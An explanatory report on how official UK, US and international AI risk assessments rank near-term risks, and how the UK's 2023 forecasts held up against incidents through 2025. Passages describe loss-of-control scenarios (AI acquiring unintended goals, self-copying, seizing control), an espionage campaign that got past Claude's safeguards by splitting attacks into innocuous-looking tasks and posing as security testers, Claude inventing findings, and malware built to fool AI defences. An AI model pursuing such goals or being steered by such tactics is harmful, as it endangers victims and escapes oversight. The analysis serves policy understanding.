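# How government and intergovernmental risk assessments rank near-term AI catastrophe risks

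## What official AI risk assessments are and how they show priority

An official AI risk assessment is a document in which a government, or a body set up by governments, describes the harm AI could do and how likely or serious that harm would be. The current run of assessments began in October 2023, when the UK government published several papers ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They usually cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, from drafting text to writing software. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day.

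Few of these documents state directly which danger has the highest priority. Readers usually have to infer it, and how far they can trust the inference depends on who wrote the document and why.

### Who writes them, and with what authority

Officials write intelligence judgements for ministers and security planners, partly from secret material. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* (2023) is a rare public example. It draws on intelligence assessments, research, expert insight and open sources. It accompanied the government's longer discussion paper, *Frontier AI* (2023), which a panel of outside experts reviewed. The government stated that the discussion paper does not represent policy.

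Scientists write the literature reviews. The main one is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts but do not control the text. The report contains no policy recommendations.

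Governments use national risk registers for planning. The UK's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of the government's internal National Security Risk Assessment. It is for people who prepare businesses and voluntary organisations for emergencies. Each risk has an owner, usually a department, that scores it.

Government test teams report on what AI models can do in trials. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols for chemistry and biology experiments.

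None of these documents requires companies to do anything. US presidential orders are binding, but mainly on federal agencies, and the declarations that countries negotiate at summits record political agreement but have no legal force. A statute can bind developers directly, as does California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53.

### Terms

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A risk domain is a class of harm that an assessment treats as one unit, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. In Annex B, the UK government grouped cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images as "digital" risks, and a class that broad will tend to rank higher than a narrow one.

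Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A malfunction is a failure of the system to operate as its developer or user intended. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, along with everyday failures such as invented facts and faulty code. Their remaining category, systemic risk, covers harm from the widespread deployment of AI, such as lost jobs. In the EU AI Act, the same term means large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

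Misuse and loss of control can overlap. The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, includes the case of a bad actor who gives an AI system an objective, such as self-preservation, that leads it to reduce human control. The paper also covers a slower route to loss of control that requires no malfunction. People could hand over more and more important decisions because AI systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking those decisions back becomes too costly or too risky.

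Near-term means within about five years of a document's date, unless the document sets its own horizon, as is often the case. Annex B, for example, looks only about 18 months ahead.

Governments define catastrophe differently. Under the California law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In the UK register, "catastrophic" is the highest of five impact levels. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, an article on an earlier edition of the register, associates that level with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. That death figure is 20 times California's, and California also counts serious injuries toward its threshold.

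### Five signs of priority

An explicit ranking is the clearest sign of priority, but few assessments include one. The UK government judged in Annex B that digital risks were the most likely to materialise and would have the highest impact to 2025, but it expected risks to political systems and societies to become as significant over the same period. It also defined "highly likely" as 80–90% and "realistic possibility" as 40–50%, so readers can check the judgements against later events.

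A risk register shows priority by scoring each risk for likelihood and impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), and the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the environment, drive the score. A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

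Officials score one scenario per risk, the "reasonable worst case", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Without a common rule, assessors could compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, as officials explained in an internal method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

Comparing the scores for misuse and accidents on that chart still requires a correction, because the likelihood covers two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and five years for all others. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 3% chance over two years is about a 7% chance over five, which would move an attack into the next higher band.

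A testing mandate shows which dangers a government considers worth paying specialists to measure, such as models helping with dangerous biology or carrying out long tasks unsupervised. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, so its choice of subjects carries some weight. That choice is biased, though, because testers can measure only what they can turn into a scored task, which is far easier for writing a laboratory protocol than for a slow decline in public trust.

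Legislators show priority by setting a threshold of harm, though this does not rank the harms above it. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin, SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk, including help with chemical or biological weapons, rather than on more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The exact threshold is a drafting choice. One California State Assembly analysis of the bill gave it as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and a later one gave it as more than 50.

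The UK also separates risks by time horizon. Acute risks are events that need an emergency response, while chronic risks, including AI, gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* of 2025 covers 26 chronic risks under seven themes, and officials assess them by a separate method. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios of AI loss of control. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) pointed to AI's existing place as a chronic risk. Chronic risks are not plotted individually on the chart of likelihood and impact, but their absence doesn't mean that officials judged them to be small.

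### Chapter order, page counts and omissions

Chapter order is a poor guide to priority. In October 2023 the UK government issued three papers that each arranged the risks differently. The discussion paper runs from societal harms to misuse to loss of control, and within misuse it covers biological and chemical weapons before cyberattacks, but it cautions that it highlights only some salient examples. Annex B puts digital risks first. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names misuse and loss of control as the two areas of focus, and refers to work on other harms by bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

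Page counts and section order can suggest different priorities within one document. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control is the sixth of eight sections on risks but the longest, at about eight pages. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks get seven pages each, and AI-generated content and criminal activity, which comes first, gets five. Neither measure is a ranking. The report concentrates on issues that remain particularly uncertain, and disputed subjects take more explaining.

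Assessments may also omit a risk for reasons other than low priority. The 2026 International AI Safety Report omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered, because its scope was narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Annex B excludes military uses. The UK government also withholds some highly sensitive risks from its public register, including some that involve conflict between states, which is a serious concern.

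### Three invented risks

Even when an assessor has numbers, the order can depend on how the assessor combines them. The three risks below are invented, and their probabilities all cover the same period. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the death toll, which gives the average number of deaths over many repetitions.

| Invented risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
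|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| B | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| C | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Ranking the risks by likelihood gives the order A, B, C, and ranking them by expected deaths gives C, B, A. Both orders are correct. An emergency planner who wants to know what they will probably have to deal with next year starts with A, while someone trying to reduce the average death toll starts with C.

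The official measures would give different results again for the three. All of them kill more than 50 people, so California's casualty threshold does not separate them. The British impact scale gives its top score of 5 for more than 1,000 deaths, so B and C would both get a 5 despite the hundredfold difference in their death tolls. B would then rank ahead of C because it is more likely, even though its expected deaths are a tenth as high.

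If the probability of C is uncertain, somewhere between 0.001% and 1%, its expected deaths range from 10 to 10,000. C could therefore rank last, below A, or have 100 times the expected deaths of B. It overtakes A at a probability of 0.002% and B at 0.01%, both within that range, so its rank is undetermined. Better data on A and B would not help, because the uncertainty is in C's probability.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven. They call it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but say that evidence on dangers that future capabilities may bring depends on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. In the 2023 discussion paper, the UK government described catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". One competent team could rank such a risk first and another could rank it last without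 either making an arithmetic error. A government that has to choose between them must either act early on weak evidence or wait for proof that may come too late, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

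## Intelligence judgements: the UK papers of 2023 and later threat assessments

Intelligence analysts routinely advise ministers before the evidence is complete. They combine secret and public sources, set an end date for the forecast, and qualify their judgements with terms such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". In British assessments, each term stands for a fixed range of probabilities.

### The probability yardstick

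The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-security agency, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. The assessment draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and expresses likelihood on a scale called the probability yardstick. The UK government also set out this scale in Annex B, its 2023 paper on generative AI, meaning AI that creates new text, images or other content.

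| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The everyday meaning of these words can mislead. An event that analysts call "unlikely" has roughly a 25% to 35% chance of happening. If they publish three "unlikely" judgements about unrelated events, the chance that at least one of the events happens is roughly 58% to 73% (1 − 0.75³ to 1 − 0.65³), even if all three judgements are sound. Readers therefore need many judgements to tell whether the analysts are accurate. Of twenty events that they call "highly likely", for example, 16 to 18 should occur.

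The bands also leave gaps, so an analyst who puts an event at 38% has to round up to "realistic possibility" or down to "unlikely". The yardstick covers only likelihood. Britain's risk register has a separate scale for impact, but Annex B has none, so the government gave no estimate of deaths or costs to support its judgement that digital risks would have the highest impact.

### Annex B: generative AI to 2025

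In Annex B, the UK government ranked digital risks first and expected political and societal risks to catch up with them. It also thought physical risks would "likely" rise as organisations built generative AI into infrastructure and buildings.

Only the judgement about physical risks has a yardstick term. The ranking that put digital risks first has no probability, which makes it harder to check against later events than the paper's numbered forecasts. The end date is also imprecise. The forecasts run "to 2025", but one passage refers to the next 18 months, which would end in April 2025 if counted from October 2023.

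The government then named six risks as the most significant that could materialise by 2025:

- Cyberattacks, which generative AI could make faster and larger by copying malicious software or tailoring phishing messages (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or opening a harmful file).
- New digital vulnerabilities in organisations that build AI into critical systems. Attackers could corrupt a model's training data, for example, or hijack its output.
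- Erosion of trust in information, as deepfakes and lifelike bots distort public debate, manipulate financial markets and undermine criminal justice.
- Political and societal influence through disinformation that is cheap to produce and closely targeted.
- Insecure use and misuse, including data leaks, discrimination and bad decisions by organisations that rely on systems they do not understand.
- Weapon instruction, in which violent groups or individuals use AI to assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones.

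The government did not rank the six against each other. The first-place ranking of the broad digital class does not mean that cyberattacks rank first, because that class also included fraud and child sexual abuse images, which have no separate entries in the list.

Weapon instruction comes last in the list, with qualifications. An attacker would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn through laboratory work and can't easily write down. The government noted that these barriers had been falling and that generative AI could speed this up. It also judged that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks by terrorists using generative AI.

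Annex B judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, and most of its specific forecasts fit that pattern. Criminals were highly likely to adopt generative AI at the same pace as everyone else, and their use of it was highly likely to increase the frequency and sophistication of scams, ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until they pay) and voice cloning. They were less likely to succeed in creating new kinds of malware. Full automation of computer hacking by 2025 was "unlikely". The government also judged it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, though this forecast is so general that it is very unlikely to be wrong.

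Loss of control is not among the six risks. The closest material in Annex B is a reference to unanticipated risks from the unpredictability of AI systems and a warning about compromised human decision-making. Annex B's exclusion of military uses partly explains the omission, because the UK government listed military systems in the discussion paper among the places where an AI system with too much control could do catastrophic damage.

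### The discussion paper

The discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, covers a much wider range of risks and makes far fewer forecasts. The societal harms it discusses are degraded public information, labour market disruption and bias. Its discussion of misuse covers disinformation as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

The government explicitly placed only one danger above the others, a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. The paper's introduction calls this the "overarching risk", but it does not appear under any of the paper's three headings (societal harms, misuse and loss of control). The government said it was discussing the other risks to spur action that would secure those benefits, so this ranking is more a statement of purpose than a finding.

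The evidence under the three headings is uneven. For biological and chemical weapons, the government reported that experts disagreed about the size of the risk and that the effect of current systems was still limited. Nobody yet knew whether frontier AI offered more than existing tools such as web search, because studies had not controlled for them. For cyberattacks, the government could cite actual use by criminals, who were already using AI to impersonate trusted voices and steal login details. But it also described the help from current models as limited, since they often gave wrong or useless answers.

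The government had to assess loss of control by considering the conditions it would require. An AI system that actively reduces human control would need to be disposed to do so, either because a person instructed it to or because it had acquired goals its developers did not intend. It would also need the ability to overcome countermeasures. The government cited many laboratory examples of systems pursuing unintended goals. It also described early signs of skill at manipulating people and at cyber offence. It reported that no existing system could autonomously persist, copy itself and adapt online, although AI agents could do some of the relevant tasks. A catastrophe would also require the system to be given, or seize, some control over something important, such as military or financial systems.

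Every step in that chain was open to dispute in 2023. Many experts thought a permanent and catastrophic loss of control was very unlikely, while many others thought it was a real possibility. Some argued that the subject distracted from present harms. Against this background, the government described the risk as hypothetical and hotly disputed. It gave no probability, and concluded that the risks it had covered needed more research "regardless of likelihood".

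### Longer horizons

In October 2023 the UK government published a second annex that looked further ahead, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. It added Annex C, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, in April 2025. Annex A includes more detail on what AI systems can do in areas such as mathematics, memory and robotics. The scenarios extend to 2030, five years beyond Annex B. Each scenario describes one way events could unfold, which can help officials test a plan but doesn't show which danger is most probable.

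The choice of horizon can decide whether a risk appears in an assessment. The UK government's discussion paper cited surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level machine intelligence more than a 10% chance by 2035. It added that critics had questioned the surveys and that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect such systems within twenty years. If a 10% chance is spread evenly over the twelve years from 2023, the chance in the first 18 months is about 1.3%. On the yardstick, that makes the development "highly unlikely" over twelve years and a "remote chance" over 18 months. Anyone who expects steady progress would put most of the probability in the later years, which would lower the early figure further. An analyst who took the danger seriously could therefore still leave it out of a paper like Annex B.

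### The National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC's assessments cover a narrower subject than the 2023 papers but give much more detail on who would benefit from AI. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covers the following two years. The agency judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, and it estimated the uplift, or extra ability, that AI would give each kind of attacker.

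| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
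| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On the agency's scale, plain "uplift" falls between "moderate uplift" and "significant uplift". The only "significant" entry in the table is for novices, in phishing and similar deception. But novices were starting from a low base, and the agency still considered highly capable states the best placed to use AI in advanced operations. An official who wants to put one group first therefore has to choose between the group that gains most from AI and the group that poses the biggest threat.

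In 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception. In its May 2025 assessment, it judged that the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps people find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. The agency saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming defences lagged or stayed the same. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by then.

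Annex B and the 2025 assessment make similarly worded forecasts about automated hacking. In 2023 the government considered it unlikely that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved. Both forecasts use the same yardstick term, but the NCSC's covers only advanced attacks, so a crude attack that ran without human help would count against only the 2023 forecast.

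The agency's limited scope affects any comparison with other risks. Its 2025 assessment excludes influence operations, so it contains no evidence on whether disinformation deserves more or less attention than hacking. Its 2024 assessment assumes no breakthrough in "transformative AI" in the period, though analysts warned that one could have significant implications for the threat. That assumption is reasonable for a two-year forecast about criminals and spies, but it means the assessment does not cover the more capable systems that concern people who worry about loss of control.

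### The US Annual Threat Assessments

US law requires the country's intelligence agencies to publish a yearly assessment of threats to the country. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies, released the latest edition, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), in March 2026. It covers the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year, and AI is one of many subjects. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists its three parts as homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors".

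The 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* puts homeland threats first. Excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026) list the top concerns as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. In prepared remarks to the Senate, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said the assessment followed the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. Because the order reflects those priorities, the placement of AI after drugs and migration is weak evidence of how dangerous the analysts think AI is.

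The assessment treats AI largely as a contest between states. Gabbard described China as the most capable competitor and said that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. She said that AI could help design weapons and that armed forces had used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. She also expected it to accelerate cyber threats, citing an August 2025 operation in which attackers used an AI tool to extort governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. She mentioned growing chemical and biological warfare capabilities separately and did not connect them with AI.

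Gabbard also touched on loss of control, calling it critical to "ensure that humans remain in control of how AI is used" and referring to machines that might act autonomously against Americans' interests. The subject had thus reached the top of American intelligence by 2026. But she gave no likelihood, timescale or mechanism, so her remark can't be compared with a forecast on the British yardstick.

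Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the 2026 edition with earlier ones. In 2024 the agencies covered fake content, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, and AI's possible role in developing new chemical weapons. They also judged that governments were likely to use generative AI to repress people beyond their own borders. In 2025 they noted Russian deepfakes but gave more attention to Russia's use of AI against drones and China's strategy for leadership in AI. The 2026 edition gave AI far more prominence but barely mentioned election interference and disinformation.

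The disappearance is hard to explain by a change in the threat. Defense One reported that AI-made disinformation had spread across global social media, and that the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, was still warning about AI in "cognitive warfare" the day before the hearing. It also noted that the Trump administration and the Republican party had spent two years dismantling American efforts against misinformation. A change in policy seems the likelier cause, though the public assessment is not enough to confirm it. Britain had expected the political and societal risks of AI to become as significant as the digital ones by 2025, but a year later the American assessment barely mentioned them.

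### Closed evidence and known adversaries

Outsiders can compare an intelligence forecast with what happened, but they can't inspect the reasoning behind it. The 2023 discussion paper has more than 270 footnotes, while Annex B and the two NCSC assessments cite no sources for their individual judgements. In 2024, for example, the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states held enough malware to train an AI model that could produce more of it. Readers can't tell whether that judgement rests on a well-placed source or an educated guess.

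Public versions also leave things out on purpose. The National Interest (2026) praised the latest American assessment for its analysis of the cyber landscape but complained that it hedged on specific operations by adversaries. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defends such gaps, arguing that naming more actors and describing their operations can make them harder to monitor quietly. This is a good defence, but it means readers can't treat silence about a threat as a judgement that the threat is small.

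Intelligence assessments are also limited because the agencies exist mainly to track hostile actors. In Annex B, the UK government defined a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". The NCSC sorted its 2024 estimates by type of attacker, with a row for each group's intent. American analysts organise much of their work around China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies can watch a hostile state recruit programmers or a criminal group advertise its tools. They have no plot to uncover when an AI system fails in a way nobody planned, or when a society slowly hands over its decisions to AI. A ranking built from their evidence will tend to place misuse above accidents even if accidents are just as dangerous.

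The focus on adversaries isn't absolute, since Annex B also covers insecure use and physical failures, which can happen without one. But early signs of a dangerous malfunction would probably appear inside the companies that build and test the models. In the same paper, the government judged it "highly likely" that governments would lack full insight into the private sector's progress.

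## The 2023 forecasts checked against incidents through 2025

Annex B is the easiest of the UK's 2023 papers to check, because the government attached yardstick terms to many of its judgements. The table covers eight of these judgements and uses 31 December 2025 as the deadline, which gives every predicted threat the most time to appear. If the forecast period is read as 18 months, it ended in April 2025, before several of the hacking cases.

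| Claim in Annex B | Stated probability | Evidence to December 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' use of generative AI will make fraud and impersonation more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (80–90%) | Over 22,000 US complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million | Correct, but the size of the increase is unknown |
| It will do the same for child sexual abuse images | Highly likely (80–90%) | AI videos found by a British hotline rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year, while still images fell | Correct, mainly because of video |
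| Less skilled attackers will carry out attacks that were beyond them | Almost certain (95–100%) | A criminal with basic coding skills built and sold ransomware | Correct |
| Criminals are less likely to succeed in creating novel malware | None | Five malware families had new AI functions, but at most one was a clear criminal success | Roughly right, cannot be scored |
| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | AI did most of the work in one spying campaign, with people approving key steps | Did not happen |
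| Political risks will become as significant as digital ones | None | Studies found no significant effect on the 2024 elections | Probably wrong, cannot be scored |
| Generative AI could help terrorists plan attacks | None ("has the potential") | Attackers in two US explosions had consulted chatbots | Happened on a small scale, cannot be scored |
| Open models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Open models came close | Did not happen |

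### Fraud and abuse images

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its internet crime figures for 2025. These made up about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints reported in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and about 4% of losses. The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

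The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and they cause large losses with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a given fraud more lucrative.

The government had forecast an increase, but the FBI has no earlier count of AI-related complaints for comparison. Total complaints rose 17% from 2024, but it isn't known how much of that rise was due to AI. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or message came from a machine, so the count of AI-related complaints partly reflects what they suspected.

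Company investigations give a better idea of how the fraud works. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025), the American developer of the Claude models, described how North Korean operatives used Claude to get remote jobs at large US technology companies. Claude helped them invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work. Previously, North Korea needed years to train people for this scheme, which earns money for the government despite sanctions.

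Data on AI-generated child sexual abuse material are better, because the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, searches for the material and assesses each item. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, up 14% on 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

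The total rose modestly even though the number of AI-generated still images fell by about 35%, from about 7,030 in 2024, as implied by the figures, to 4,586 in 2025, as reported in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have failed to recognize more of the stills as AI-generated. The IWF reported that AI images no longer reliably looked polished and that many now resembled ordinary photographs. AI images made up only 1% of all the abuse images it recorded in 2025, but some of the other 99% could be AI images that analysts did not recognize.

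### Malware

Whether the government's forecast about malware came true depends on what counts as novel. In the same August 2025 publication, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware and sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have built essential parts, such as the encryption, without help. The programs were new, but ransomware is an old type of malware. The case is better evidence for the government's "almost certain" judgement about less skilled attackers. The first sales offer, in January 2025, falls within even the shorter forecast period.

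A stricter test is whether the malware did something earlier malware could not. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with new AI functions that the group detected that year, of which three were in real use and two were experimental.

The forecast was about criminals, so most of the five programs are poor evidence against it. PROMPTSTEAL queried a language model for commands while running on a victim's computer, but Google attributed it to a Russian government group. PROMPTFLUX prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code to evade antivirus software. Its file names suggested that ordinary criminals were behind it, but it could not yet break into a network. PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept for ransomware, and FRUITSHELL merely contained text intended to fool AI security systems.

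That leaves QUIETVAULT, which stole software developers' login tokens and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for more secrets. Google saw it in use but did not name an operator in its summary. One possible criminal success in two years is consistent with "less likely", but the phrase is so vague that several more would have been too.

### GTG-1002 and the automation of hacking

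The hardest forecast to score is the one about fully automated hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

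The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. A typical attack went through five stages:

1. A person chose the target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, found weaknesses and prepared a way to exploit them.
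3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords and tested where they worked. A person authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched the stolen data for anything of intelligence value, and a person decided what to keep.

In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. To extract a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work overall.

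That share appears to exclude the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the framework the hardest part of the system and said people had to build it. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, but described it as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

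Outsiders can't verify the 80–90% figure from what Anthropic published. The company inferred it from the volume and speed of requests, which at times reached several per second. That speed shows the requests were automated, but conventional hacking tools are fast too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber-security agency, pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise.

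These indicators are technical traces, such as the attackers' tools and the computers they used. Other organisations can look for the same traces in their own systems, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, and without the indicators potential victims can't tell whether GTG-1002 attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, has since listed the campaign, but its description closely follows Anthropic's and doesn't independently confirm it.

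The score is the same whether or not Anthropic's account is fully accurate, because even in that account people picked the targets, approved each escalation and checked the output. The campaign was therefore not fully automated, and under the 18-month reading it also came five months too late to count. An extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 and which is apparently the one Gabbard later cited to the Senate, was also too late under that reading. It was not fully automated either, since a criminal was directing Claude even though Claude chose which data to steal and worked out the ransom demands.

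The government never defined "fully automate", so a closer case could have been impossible to score. Computer worms were spreading without human guidance decades before generative AI, so the phrase has to mean more than an attack that runs unattended. A sensible test is whether AI replaced skilled people from choosing the target to stealing the data. No public case had met that test by December 2025, and incidents involving AI agents in 2026 came after the deadline.

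### Elections

The government expected political risks to become as significant as digital ones by 2025. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum similarly ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. Large elections that year were a good test of these forecasts.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed every case of AI use that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found that half the uses were not deceptive, and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

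The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, studied the UK, French and European Parliament elections. According to CTech, it identified 27 AI-generated disinformation campaigns and found no evidence that they significantly affected the results. The campaigns mostly reached small groups of people who already agreed with them. In a related British survey, 5.7% of respondents said they had come across political deepfakes.

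Low production costs mattered less than many people had feared. A fake phone message in President Biden's voice, sent in January 2024, took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to PolitiFact. It stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the main false stories before the US election, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Politicians and their supporters spread those stories without AI.

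Brookings objected that there was too little data to conclude that AI had not mattered. This is a reasonable objection to any claim of zero effect, since researchers can study only the fakes that somebody recognised, but it gives less support to the government's forecast that political risks would match digital ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, also reported little sign of that. Propagandists from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were using Gemini to save time, but Google's investigators had found no breakthrough and had not seen the content from those Gemini sessions in circulation.

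The forecast also included a slower loss of public trust, which election studies do not measure. Because the government gave no measure of significance, someone could still defend the forecast by pointing to declining trust. On the public record, though, digital harms far exceeded political ones.

### Attack planning and open models

The government wrote that generative AI "has the potential" to improve terrorists' attack planning. The forecast was only about potential, so an absence of attacks could not have disproved it.

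At least two cases in the United States are relevant. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel had used ChatGPT during his planning. That June, federal prosecutors said in court papers that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Neither case establishes uplift, because both men might have found the same information through a web search. In the Palm Springs case, prosecutors also charged a second man with supplying chemicals. That fits the government's view that attackers would still depend on physical supplies, although this bomber was able to get them.

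The government forecast that open models, which anyone can download and run, would remain less capable than the best commercial ones. This was correct, but by a small margin. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that it reported to be roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. By then OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger successor. Open models later beat the best commercial ones on some individual tests, but the forecast was about overall capability.

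### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

The middle of the "unlikely" band is 30%. Full automation of hacking did not happen, so the government's score for that claim is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. If it had happened, the score would have been (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Someone who answered 50% to every question would always score 0.25.

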